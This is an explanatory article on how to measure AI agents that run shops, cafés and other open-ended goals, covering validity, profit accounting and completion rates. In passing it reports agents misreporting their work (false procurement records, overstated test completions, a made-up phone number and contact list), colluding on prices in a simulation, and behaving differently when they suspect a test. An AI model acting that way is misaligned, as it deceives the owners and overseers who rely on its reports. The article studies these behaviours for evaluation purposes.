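# How to measure the results of AI agents given open-ended goals

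## What it takes to turn an open-ended goal into a number

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to software that lets it act, such as by sending email, browsing the web, changing a price or ordering stock. Engineers call this software the scaffold. It provides tools, a memory, and a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Most agents do jobs with a clear end, such as fixing a fault in a program. Since 2025, several groups have also left agents to work for weeks or months on open-ended goals, such as running a shop at a profit or raising money for charity. These goals have no fixed end state and many acceptable ways to pursue them. A run is one continuous deployment of an agent, or a team of agents, on one such goal.

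Benchmarks are the standard way to measure agents on jobs with a clear end. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rule for scoring it. On SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming agents, a solution passes if it makes the failing tests of a real software project pass without breaking any others. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed a task. "Run this shop" doesn't meet that standard, because one experienced shopkeeper might want a profit by the end of the first quarter while another might accept a loss until the shop found its customers. Both views are reasonable, and the job has no end point at which to score it.

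Much of the evidence on such goals comes from a handful of experiments. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety, let a version of Claude run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a second phase, which used newer models and added machines in New York and London. Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, and has since put a Claude-based agent named Luna in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human staff.

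AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives models from competing developers their own computers and a shared group chat, and sets them a new goal every few weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists highlights from as recently as July 2026. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRUX, a series of real-world trials that began with an agent publishing a simple phone app.

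### Six decisions, worked through for a snack shop

Social scientists have long had to put numbers on things like democracy or media bias, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI should borrow their procedure. It starts with a background concept, the loose set of meanings that a word carries. The evaluator narrows this to an explicit definition, which states what observable things count and how they combine. The evaluator then builds an instrument, such as a scoring rule or instructions for human markers, and applies it to get a measurement. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what the number measures.

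For an agent's run the procedure comes down to six decisions. Suppose the goal is to run a snack shop well, in an office.

The first decision is which construct, or quality, to measure. The instructions in Project Vend told the agent to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's published assessment also considered whether the agent found good suppliers, whether it refused harmful orders, and that for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Evidently, Anthropic cared about more than profit when judging how well the agent did. An office manager might want staff to be able to buy what they ask for, prices to cover the shop's costs, and the shop to deal honestly with its customers. These are three constructs, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks,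 recommends measuring such components separately. The example here therefore covers only the first, whether staff can buy what they ask for.

The next step is to choose which events to count. Suppose that over eight weeks staff ask for 200 items, the agent agrees to stock 160 of them, and 120 appear on the shelf. (These figures, and the others about this shop, are invented.) Does an item count if it arrives after the person who wanted it has left the company, or if it costs three times the supermarket price? It seems best to decide this before the run, because afterwards everyone knows which answer makes the agent look better.

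The next step is to choose the unit and the exposure, which is the amount of time or opportunity over which one counts, and so the denominator. The agent filled 120 of all 200 requests, or 60%. It filled 75% of the 160 requests it accepted, but an agent could raise that figure by turning down everything difficult. One could also report 15 filled requests a week or, if the shop has two machines, 7.5 per machine per week. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in several companies' offices, with one agent or a set of agents managing each location, so a figure per machine would differ from a figure per agent.

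The choice of time window can change the result as much. Suppose the agent accepted 80 requests in each half of the run, and filled 50 in the first four weeks and 70 in the last four. Its fill rate for the last four weeks alone is 87.5%. An evaluator could justify leaving out the early weeks as a settling-in period, but only by saying so in advance.

The result also depends on who records the events. If a human restocker keeps the delivery log, the count is 120. If the evaluator relies on the agent's own notes, the count might be 132, and the rate becomes 82.5%. Agents' own records can be wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Vendo, a shopkeeping agent, lost track of several orders under a flood of requests and recorded items as procured when they were not. Tekofsky found that one Claude model in AI Village claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests after doing only a fraction of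 them.

The last decision is what to compare the result with. A rate of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what a human shopkeeper, or a simple rule that reorders whatever sold last week, would have achieved in the same office. The most demanding comparison is with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the agent; perhaps staff would have bought the same snacks across the street. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulated shop scored by its money balance after a year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Without that figure, a balance of several thousand dollars might look like a great success. But a different estimate would change the assessment of the agent even if its balance were the same.

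So one eight-week record yields 60%, 75%, 82.5% or 87.5%, and nobody has made an arithmetical mistake.

### Does the number track the quality, and would two people get the same one?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the quality it stands for. Most usable scores are proxies. People choose them because they are easy to count and expect them to track that quality. A shop's bank balance is a proxy for business competence, but it can change for other reasons. Anthropic noted that the second phase of Project Vend went better partly because customers had begun to tire of pestering the agent for discounts, which could raise profit without any gain in the agent's skill. A score can also understate how well an agent did. In a test Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It got the customer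 a better result but failed the test as written.

Where ground truth exists, meaning an accepted record of the true result, checking a score is simple. The restocker can photograph the shelf. For "well run" there is no photograph. Wallach and colleagues make the general point that abstract concepts come without agreed labels to check against, and so the evaluator has to build a case from several kinds of indirect evidence. The shop's rate of filled requests shows what this involves:

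- **Content validity** asks whether the definition covers what matters. A rate of filled requests misses the people who gave up asking.
- **Convergent validity** asks whether the measure agrees with other sound measures of the same thing, such as a staff survey.
- **Discriminant validity** asks whether it stays apart from things it should not measure. If the rate merely follows how many people came into the office that month, something is wrong.
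- **Predictive validity** asks whether it forecasts something outside itself, for instance whether staff still use the shop next quarter.
- **Consequential validity** concerns what the measure does to people and systems once it is in use. An agent under orders to raise the rate has a reason to decline awkward requests.

This takes a lot of work, and many evaluators skip it. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity, and those benchmarks mostly used tasks that were much better defined than running a shop.

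Reliability of measurement is a separate matter: would two scorers, given the same run, arrive at the same number? For till receipts they nearly always would. For a judgement such as "did the agent treat this customer honestly?" they may not. The usual check is to have two people score the same sample independently and then correct their agreement for chance. One such correction, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, is

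κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

where p is the share of cases on which the scorers agree and q is the number of categories they can choose from. If two people sort 100 invented conversations into "honest" and "not honest" and agree on 85, then κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Bean and colleagues ran this check on themselves. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and the mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that would correspond to about 76% agreement, compared with 50% by chance. The reviewers were experts with a written codebook, so people scoring weeks of an agent's conversations should probably not expect to do better without a lot of practice. High agreement also doesn't make a measure good, since two people can count an agent's outgoing emails identically without learning whether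 the shop is any good.

Even with a perfectly reliable scorer, the same agent with the same goal may do well in one run and badly in the next. A simulation can be run five times to see how much the results vary, but this isn't possible with Luna's shop, which runs only once.

### Result and conduct

Anthropic distinguishes the outcome of a trial, which is the final state of the world, from the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent did and wrote. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Measures of results use the outcome, such as money in the account or snacks on the shelf, while measures of conduct, such as counts of false statements or unauthorised payments, rely mostly on the transcript.

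An agent can score well on results and badly on conduct. After losing track of its orders, Vendo bought everything in a rush the night before the conference that the goods were for, and, according to Fortune, they arrived just in time. That earns full marks on a measure of result, but a measure of conduct counts several false entries in the books against it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a starker case, in which three models running rival simulated machines could email one another and began coordinating prices. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that figure doesn't show whether the money came from good shopkeeping or price-fixing. Good conduct can also cost money. The Project Vend agent turned down orders for harmful goods, which can only have lowered its takings.

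*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trend towards the view that evaluators should ask whether an agent reached the goal, not how. One argument for this view is that an owner pays for results. Judging only by results is often reasonable for a short task with a checkable end. It seems less reasonable over a run of months, because false order records that happened to do no harm in June are still a reason to expect trouble in July.

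### Whose score is it?

As Anthropic points out, an agent's score always measures the model and the scaffold together. In a working shop, it usually reflects the work of human helpers too. Between the phases of Project Vend, Anthropic replaced the model, rewrote the instructions, added customer-tracking software, let the agent see what it had paid for each item, improved its web search, made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and installed a second agent as its manager. Loss-making weeks became rare, but nobody can tell from the accounts how much of that was due to the model, because the changes overlapped. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes and that the managing agent may have been a hindrance. Staff still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble with customers.

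Luna's dismissal of an employee shows how hard it can be to assign credit for a result. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. It is fair to record that the shop dealt with persistent lateness, but doubtful that the model should get the credit.

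Other agents similarly make the score harder to interpret. In AI Village, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and Tekofsky estimates that this took up more than eight hours of everyone's time. She describes the project's findings as existence proofs, evidence that a behaviour can happen, rather than controlled measurements. An owner deciding whether to keep an AI-run shop can accept a score that reflects the whole arrangement, because the owner is buying all of it. But a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better has to change only the model and keep the scaffold and helpers the same.

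### The case for reading the logs

A number can go wrong in so many ways that it may be the wrong thing to aim for. This is roughly the position of Kapoor and colleagues, who favour what they call open-world evaluations. These use a very small number of long tasks, mostly in real settings. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and the main method is close reading of the agent's logs. In the essay version of the paper, they describe the tasks as ones whose success "can't be neatly specified or automatically graded".

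They argue that a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so scores can rise without the underlying ability improving. Automatic grading can also underrate a capable agent, for example by failing it for getting stuck on a website's test for robots. Estimating average performance requires large samples, but an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) cost about $20,000, too much to repeat hundreds of times. If the aim is early warning of what agents can do under good conditions, a single well-documented success may be enough. Logs can also reveal behavior that the outcome doesn't. In the first CRUX trial, Apple approved the app, but the logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number on the review form.

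The invented phone number is the most persuasive evidence here for reading logs, but it also supports counting. Nobody would have thought to count invented contact details before reading the log. An evaluator can now count them in the next run, and only a count will show whether this happens often or happened once.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. One success is also weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so no one can read them completely, and human help makes it unclear how much of the result to credit to the agent. Counting helps with most of these problems, and the CRUX team did record whether Apple published the app, how many times people stepped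 in and why, and what the run cost. Kapoor and colleagues object to basing the verdict on a single aggregate figure.

Without numbers, Anthropic argues, a team waits for complaints and cannot tell a real decline from noise. Numbers also help people who cannot read every log, such as someone with shops in three cities. If the rule for calculating a number is stated, an outsider can check the result, whereas a narrative depends on which episodes its writer chose. Kapoor and colleagues themselves observe that accounts of these experiments often come only from the people who ran them.

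AlShikh and colleagues propose eleven metrics meant to work for any agent in any business. Their goal completion rate counts success "as defined by task owners", so the owners still have to make the hard decisions about what success means. They tried the metrics on 3,000 simulated task results, drawn from distributions whose averages they had set beforehand for each type of agent, so the winning type's completion rate of 88.8% reflects those settings. The simulation shows that one can compute the formulas, but not whether they track anything in a real business.

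The first Project Vend report is a modest example of combining a number with a written assessment. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value alongside a performance review, which concluded that it would not hire the agent. The review explains that the chart drops steeply because the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and, without looking anything up, priced them below what it had paid.

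## Profit and loss

Money is the obvious measure when an agent runs a business, and most published experiments use it in some form. Anthropic charted the net value of its office shop, Andon Labs ranks models in Vending-Bench 2 by bank balance, and news reports tend to give sales. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### From revenue to net worth

Revenue is the value of everything a business sells during a period. Gross profit is revenue minus what the business paid for the goods it sold, and gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue. Operating profit is gross profit minus the costs of running the business, such as rent, wages and software. All of these describe a period, whereas the cash balance is the money in the account on a particular day. Net worth on that day is cash plus whatever else the business owns, including unsold stock, minus whatever it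 owes.

Take an invented month in which an agent's snack shop has revenue of $5,000.

| Cost | Amount | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | $3,200 | +$1,800 |
| Rent | $1,000 | +$800 |
| Human labour | $900 | −$100 |
| Model costs | $400 | −$500 |

An evaluator who stops at gross profit can report $1,800 and a margin of 36%, even though the result after all costs is a loss of $500.

Call this invented month run A, and suppose two other agents run identical shops. Each starts with $3,000 in cash and pays the same $2,300 for rent, labour and the model. In run A, the owner puts in an extra $500 when cash runs low. Run B sells less than run A, at higher prices, and ends with $1,500 of unsold goods. Run C sells the least, at the highest prices, and ends the month owing a supplier $1,000.

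| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Gross margin | 36% | 50% | 55% |
| Operating profit | −$500 | −$300 | −$650 |
| Cash at month end | $3,000 | $1,200 | $3,350 |
| Net worth at month end | $3,000 | $2,700 | $2,350 |

Each run comes first on something. Run C has the most cash and also the largest loss, because it hasn't paid its supplier. Run B has the least cash and the smallest loss, because its money is sitting on shelves. Run A leads on net worth only because of the owner's $500. Leaving tax and interest aside, and valuing stock at what it cost,

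net worth at the end = net worth at the start + operating profit + money the owner puts in − money the owner takes out

so agents that start level will finish in the same order on profit and on net worth unless somebody adds or withdraws money. Cash has no such tie to profit. Joneson (2026), in *Why your 'profitable' franchise unit may be quietly draining cash*, describes the same thing in human businesses: a restaurant shows a profit on its monthly statement while its owner keeps moving money over from other branches to pay its bills.

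### Which costs belong to the agent?

An owner deciding whether to keep the shop needs to count every cost, but someone comparing two agents may want to count only the costs that the agents' decisions can change. If the owner signed the lease before the run, subtracting the same $1,000 rent from each agent's result doesn't change their ranking, although it can turn a profit into a loss. At Andon Market, however, the agent, Luna, signed the lease, according to the podcast episode *World's first AI store manager*, so the rent partly reflects the agent's judgement.

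Labour costs are harder to assign. In Project Vend's first phase, Anthropic told Claude that Andon Labs would charge by the hour for physical work such as restocking but would answer questions for free. The agent therefore had a financial reason to limit restocking, but not to limit the time people spent answering its questions. In the second phase, Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to put logos on tungsten cubes, and Anthropic reports that this made it much easier to sell some of the cubes at a profit. Unless the shop paid for the machine, Andon Labs subsidised part of that profit.

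Profit calculations should also include the cost of running the model. AI companies charge developers by the token, so an agent that deliberates for an hour over a price costs more than one that decides at once, and leaving out token costs hides that difference. In a small business, these costs can be as large as revenue. Andon Labs has an agent named Mona running a café in Stockholm, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days Mona's token costs match or exceed the day's revenue.

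It seems best to publish every cost along with two profit figures, one after the costs that the agent controls and one after all costs. If the owner set the rent in the invented month above, those figures are +$500 and −$500. The first is fairer for comparing agents, and the second is the owner's actual profit or loss.

### How Vending-Bench keeps score

Andon Labs has changed what it counts. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version of its vending machine simulation. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches the web for products and emails wholesalers, whose replies come from another language model.

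A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, a model sets a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer, and adds random noise. As an invented example, suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and sells 10 a day at a reference price of $2, with an elasticity of −1. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales to 8 a day. Revenue falls from $20 to $19.20, but gross profit rises from $10 to $11.20. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items per run, against 344 for a human volunteer, but it priced them too low and finished with an average net worth of $582, against the volunteer's $844.

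The first version of Vending-Bench scored agents by net worth, which included cash in hand, cash still in the vending machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Counting stock is reasonable, since otherwise an agent that restocked on the last day would seem to have lost the money it spent. But the rule also counts goods at full wholesale price when they may never sell. Backlund and Petersson found that only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than the initial $500, and that run did not have the highest net worth. In the run that did, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storeroom.

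An agent that gave up could also outscore one that made sales. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and kept $476, the starting money less $24 in fees. GPT-4o sold an average of 258 items per run and finished with an average of $335. An owner would be better off with the $476, but the run that produced it hardly seems like better shopkeeping. Backlund and Petersson also recorded how long sales continued in each run, which helps to distinguish the two cases.

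Version 2 scores agents only on their bank balance after one simulated year. Andon Labs says it made the change to simplify the scoring and give agents an exact target. It tells agents in the instructions that unrealised profits don't count. Every agent that stays solvent also gets the same amount of time. The original stopped each run after 2,000 messages, so some agents had many more days to trade than others. Using the bank balance removes the need to value unsold stock, but it rewards agents for running down their stock before the year ends, which an owner planning a second year of business would not want.

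The score is an average over five runs because single runs vary so much. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907, yet o3-mini increased its net worth in four of its five runs and Sonnet in three. Someone who could pay for only one run might reasonably have picked o3-mini. The human figure of $844 comes from one person who played once, for five hours, so it doesn't show how much people's results vary.

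The table combines Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard with three results from the company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the same month. Those three models had six runs each. The last column gives what the model's developer charges for one simulated year, for the models whose charges Andon Labs compared.

| Model | Average balance | Spread | Model cost per run |
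|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | $476 |

GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Claude Opus 5 is much more convincing if the reported spreads are standard deviations than if they are standard errors, meaning uncertainties of the average itself. If they are standard deviations, the uncertainty of each five-run average is the spread divided by √5, or about $480 for Astra and $936 for Opus 5. The uncertainty of the difference between them is then √(480² + 936²), or about $1,050, and Astra's lead is four times as large. If the spreads are already standard errors, the lead is a little under twice the uncertainty of the difference. In either case, the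 $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is too small to show that one is better.

The type of average can also change the ranking. Andon Labs lets readers switch the leaderboard to a geometric mean, which multiplies the results of the five runs together and takes the fifth root. Suppose one agent makes $9,000 in every run, while another makes $12,000 in four runs and $500 in the fifth (again invented). The second agent has the higher ordinary average, $9,700, but its geometric mean is only about $6,355, because one very low result pulls a geometric mean down sharply. An owner who could not survive a run that bad should probably prefer the geometric mean.

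Subtracting each model's cost would shrink GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381. The correct adjustment may differ, because the simulation seems to charge for tokens already. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If so, the balance already includes a simulated token bill at the same price for every model, whereas the real bills differ eightfold.

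The top-earning agent made about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would make. That estimate assumes roughly $206 a day for 302 days.

A newer result raises doubts about what the balance measures. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). The model recognised the simulation and recalled details of the original paper, including how it modelled demand. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the benchmark does include suppliers who cheat. Still, its low balance may partly reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test, and it might behave differently in a shop with real customers.

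### Shops with real customers

Project Vend was the first of these real shops, and it lost money in its first phase. Besides the metal cubes, Anthropic lists several ordinary retail mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a drink that staff could take free from the fridge next door. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. In about a month, it raised a price in response to strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

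The rarity of loss-making weeks in the second phase doesn't show that every location was doing well, because Anthropic's chart combines them all, and a good week in New York could hide a bad one in London. The company also wrote that the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. One of the overlapping changes to the set-up was the addition of an AI manager, which also set sales targets. After Anthropic installed it, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up revenue as well.

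Anthropic then gave a machine to reporters at the Wall Street Journal to see how the agents would cope with hostile customers outside its control. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before the business went broke. Because the reporters were trying to get things free, the loss is better evidence of how poorly the agent resisted manipulation than of how it would have served an ordinary office.

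Andon Market is a larger business than Project Vend. *World's first AI store manager* describes how Luna received $100,000 and used it to lease premises, negotiate with suppliers and hire staff. The shop has to cover rent and wages, whereas Project Vend's published instructions mention a charge for labour but none for rent. Breaking even is therefore a stricter test for the shop than for Project Vend's office fridge. The shop also has more set-up spending to recover, and a few early months of losses would be normal under a human owner too.

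The Stockholm café shows how much the result depends on when it is measured. The café opened in mid-April 2026, with human baristas and an agent based on Google's Gemini doing most of the management. By May it had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports spending of over $16,000, which is the amount by which the original budget had fallen. If the sales revenue went into the same account, the café had spent closer to $22,000.

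Accounts also differ on how the money was spent. Landymore blames needless supplies, including 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution attributes much of the spending to one-time set-up costs, which seems more plausible because gloves and napkins are cheap. The distinction matters for judging the agent, because equipment and permits can serve the café for years and so aren't a loss in the way unwanted gloves are.

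By November, long after the set-up had ended, the café was still not profitable. Tuutti reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. The café took roughly $200 a day in its first weeks, and ten purchases would have to average $20 each to match that, so sales have probably fallen a long way. Andon Labs' chart of the café's results leaves out fixed costs, so the café may have lost money even on days that look good on the chart. The chart also can't show how much difference the model makes, because Andon Labs changed the model at about the time the launch publicity ended, and fewer curious visitors could lower sales whatever the new model did.

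The newest experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), gives agents even more freedom: models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and 77 hours to trade. All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models.

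| Model | Revenue, five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $697.91 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $128 | −$256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first by profit, although it sold nothing and ranks last by revenue. Claude Fable 5.2, which made 11 of the 12 sales, ranks first by revenue. An agent that left all five accounts untouched would have ranked above them all by profit.

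### Is a profitable agent a competent one?

These cases suggest several reasons why profit may not reflect business skill. The simplest is subsidy, since free space, unpaid help and donated equipment all raise profit without any contribution from the agent. An evaluator can account for this by deducting what an outside business would pay for them, although someone then has to choose the prices.

The effect of novelty is harder to remove. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that many of the café's customers were amused to visit a place with an AI in charge. A human manager with the same menu would not have had those customers, so some of the early sales were due to the experiment itself. At Anthropic, novelty hurt the agent's results because staff enjoyed talking it into discounts. In both cases, sales after the novelty has worn off are better evidence, which is one reason to give the café's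 November figures more weight than those from May.

Accountants usually value unsold stock at what it cost or what it would sell for, whichever is lower. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The first Vending-Bench formula would count those tomatoes at their full wholesale price. The accountants' rule would value them at close to nothing, which seems clearly better here.

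Measuring over a short period causes the opposite error, making a new business look worse than it is. A hypothetical business that spends $12,000 on equipment expected to last five years can charge the whole sum to the first month, or $200 to each of 60 months. The cash balance drops by the full $12,000 at once. Advertising can also bring in later sales, but it is harder to know how much of its cost to spread over future months. Claude Fable 5.2's funeral-programme business took in $338 in 77 hours and lost $503. Some of that loss would have been an investment if the advertising had brought in customers who returned, but three days of trading is too short to tell. A short window therefore favours agents that spend little, which is roughly what the ranking shows. Faisal also reports that Fable turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by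 people. That comparison is a better indicator of selling skill than the loss is.

Even when the accounts are perfect, profit depends partly on luck, especially in a real shop that runs only once. The same kind of agent did modestly well with customers at Anthropic but failed with those at the Wall Street Journal.

Profit is nevertheless a defensible measure, partly because it is hard to fake when other people have to hand over their money. One night in Project Vend, the shopkeeping agent and its AI manager congratulated each other on having gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline", but the pipeline would not have counted as profit. Profit also depends on many skills. The agent has to find suppliers, bargain, set prices and keep track of orders for months, and a serious weakness in any of these will usually cost money. The notes to Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs'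 founders, argue similarly that exam-like scores are useful but miss part of how a model performs in the real world, and that running a business can reveal more of it.

This defence is strongest when someone other than the agent keeps the accounts, and when the agents being compared face the same customers and costs for the same length of time. Vending-Bench 2 largely meets those conditions, so its large gaps in balance probably reflect differences in the ability to make money in the simulation, whether fairly or by deceiving suppliers. But a balance depends on many skills and cannot show which of them an agent lacked. Agents can also come first through very different behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with real money by hardly trading, whereas its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came first in the simulation by trading well for a year.

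## Goal completion

An agent that hardly traded has not done its job, even if it ranked first on profit. Completion measures address this problem by comparing what the agent achieved with what somebody wanted. However, evaluators use "completed" in at least four ways, so the same work can pass under one and fail under another.

### Four meanings of "completed"

Suppose an owner tells an agent to get a snack shop ready to open on 1 June, and lists ten things that must be in place, including a permit, a price list, stock on the shelves and a working card reader. On the day, nine are in place and the card reader doesn't work. (The example is invented.)

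| Measure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | All ten things must be in place | Not completed |
| Share of milestones | Things in place, divided by ten | 90% |
| Rubric score | Points by importance, with 40 of 100 for the card reader | 60% |
| Client acceptance | Would the owner open the shop like this? | Yes, if customers carry cash |

A rubric is a marking scheme that, unlike a list of milestones, can give partial marks for quality, for instance to a price list with mistakes in it. AlShikh and colleagues propose measuring quality separately from their goal completion rate, by averaging evaluators' marks. In their example, five insurance claims get 9, 8, 9, 7 and 8 out of ten, an average of 8.2. The average does not show whether the claim that got a 7 was good enough to send out.

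The completion rate summarizes yes-or-no verdicts over many tasks as the number of tasks completed divided by the number attempted. A single long run is only one task, so its rate can only be 0% or 100%, which is one reason to use milestones for long runs. A yes-or-no verdict still makes sense when the work has no value until the last step is done. For example, an expense claim that the agent fills in perfectly but never submits pays nothing. Similarly, the first CRUX trial was judged by whether Apple published the app.

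### How far full and partial credit diverge

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) reports both full and partial completion on 108 computer tasks, such as assembling an expense claim from receipts scattered across an email account and a bank's website. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have 27.25 checkpoints on average, scored on the computer's final state, so an agent can take any route. The paper argues that pass-or-fail marking is too coarse for tasks this long, because an agent that makes no progress gets the same zero as one that does nearly everything but skips the final check.

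*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a scaffold on the same tasks, states the two scores exactly. The binary score is the share of tasks on which the agent's final score is 1. The partial score is the average final score over all the tasks. If B is the first and P the second, the average score on the tasks that the agent did not complete is

(P − B) / (1 − B)

The last column of the table uses this formula. The first two rows come from Yuan and colleagues' June 2026 paper, and the others come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of early December.

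| Model | Complete | Partial | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5, second-highest effort | 33.3% | 73.1% | 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, highest effort | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |

Two pairs of models change order depending on whether they are ranked by partial credit or by tasks completed. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes clearly fewer tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 completes more tasks than Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, but gets less done on the ones it doesn't finish. Someone who plans to repair the agent's work by hand might prefer the model with more partial credit, but the completion column is more useful to someone who plans to use the work as it is.

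The newest figures call for some caution. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort a second time, with 31.4% complete and 68.3% partial, and doesn't explain the difference. The two entries are 13 points apart on completion, a larger gap than between most neighbouring models on the list. Scores can also vary with the marker, because about 11.5% of the total score depends on a language model's judgement, for example of whether an email suits its context. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this, while *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same Qwen model that was doing the tasks.

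Partial and complete scores are also easy to confuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial scores, since the leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7% partial and 27.3% complete. A reader who took 72.6% for a completion rate would think GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of Claude Opus 5, at 44.3%, when it may be slightly behind.

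The gap between the partial score and the completion rate depends partly on how many requirements the evaluator writes down. If an agent had a 97% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, and the chances were independent, it would complete only 0.97²⁷, or about 44%, of tasks. With a 78% chance at each checkpoint, it would complete about one task in a thousand. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 78% but completes 44% of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Still, an evaluator who splits a goal into more requirements and adds a few new ones will usually lower the completion rate, even if the agent stays the same.

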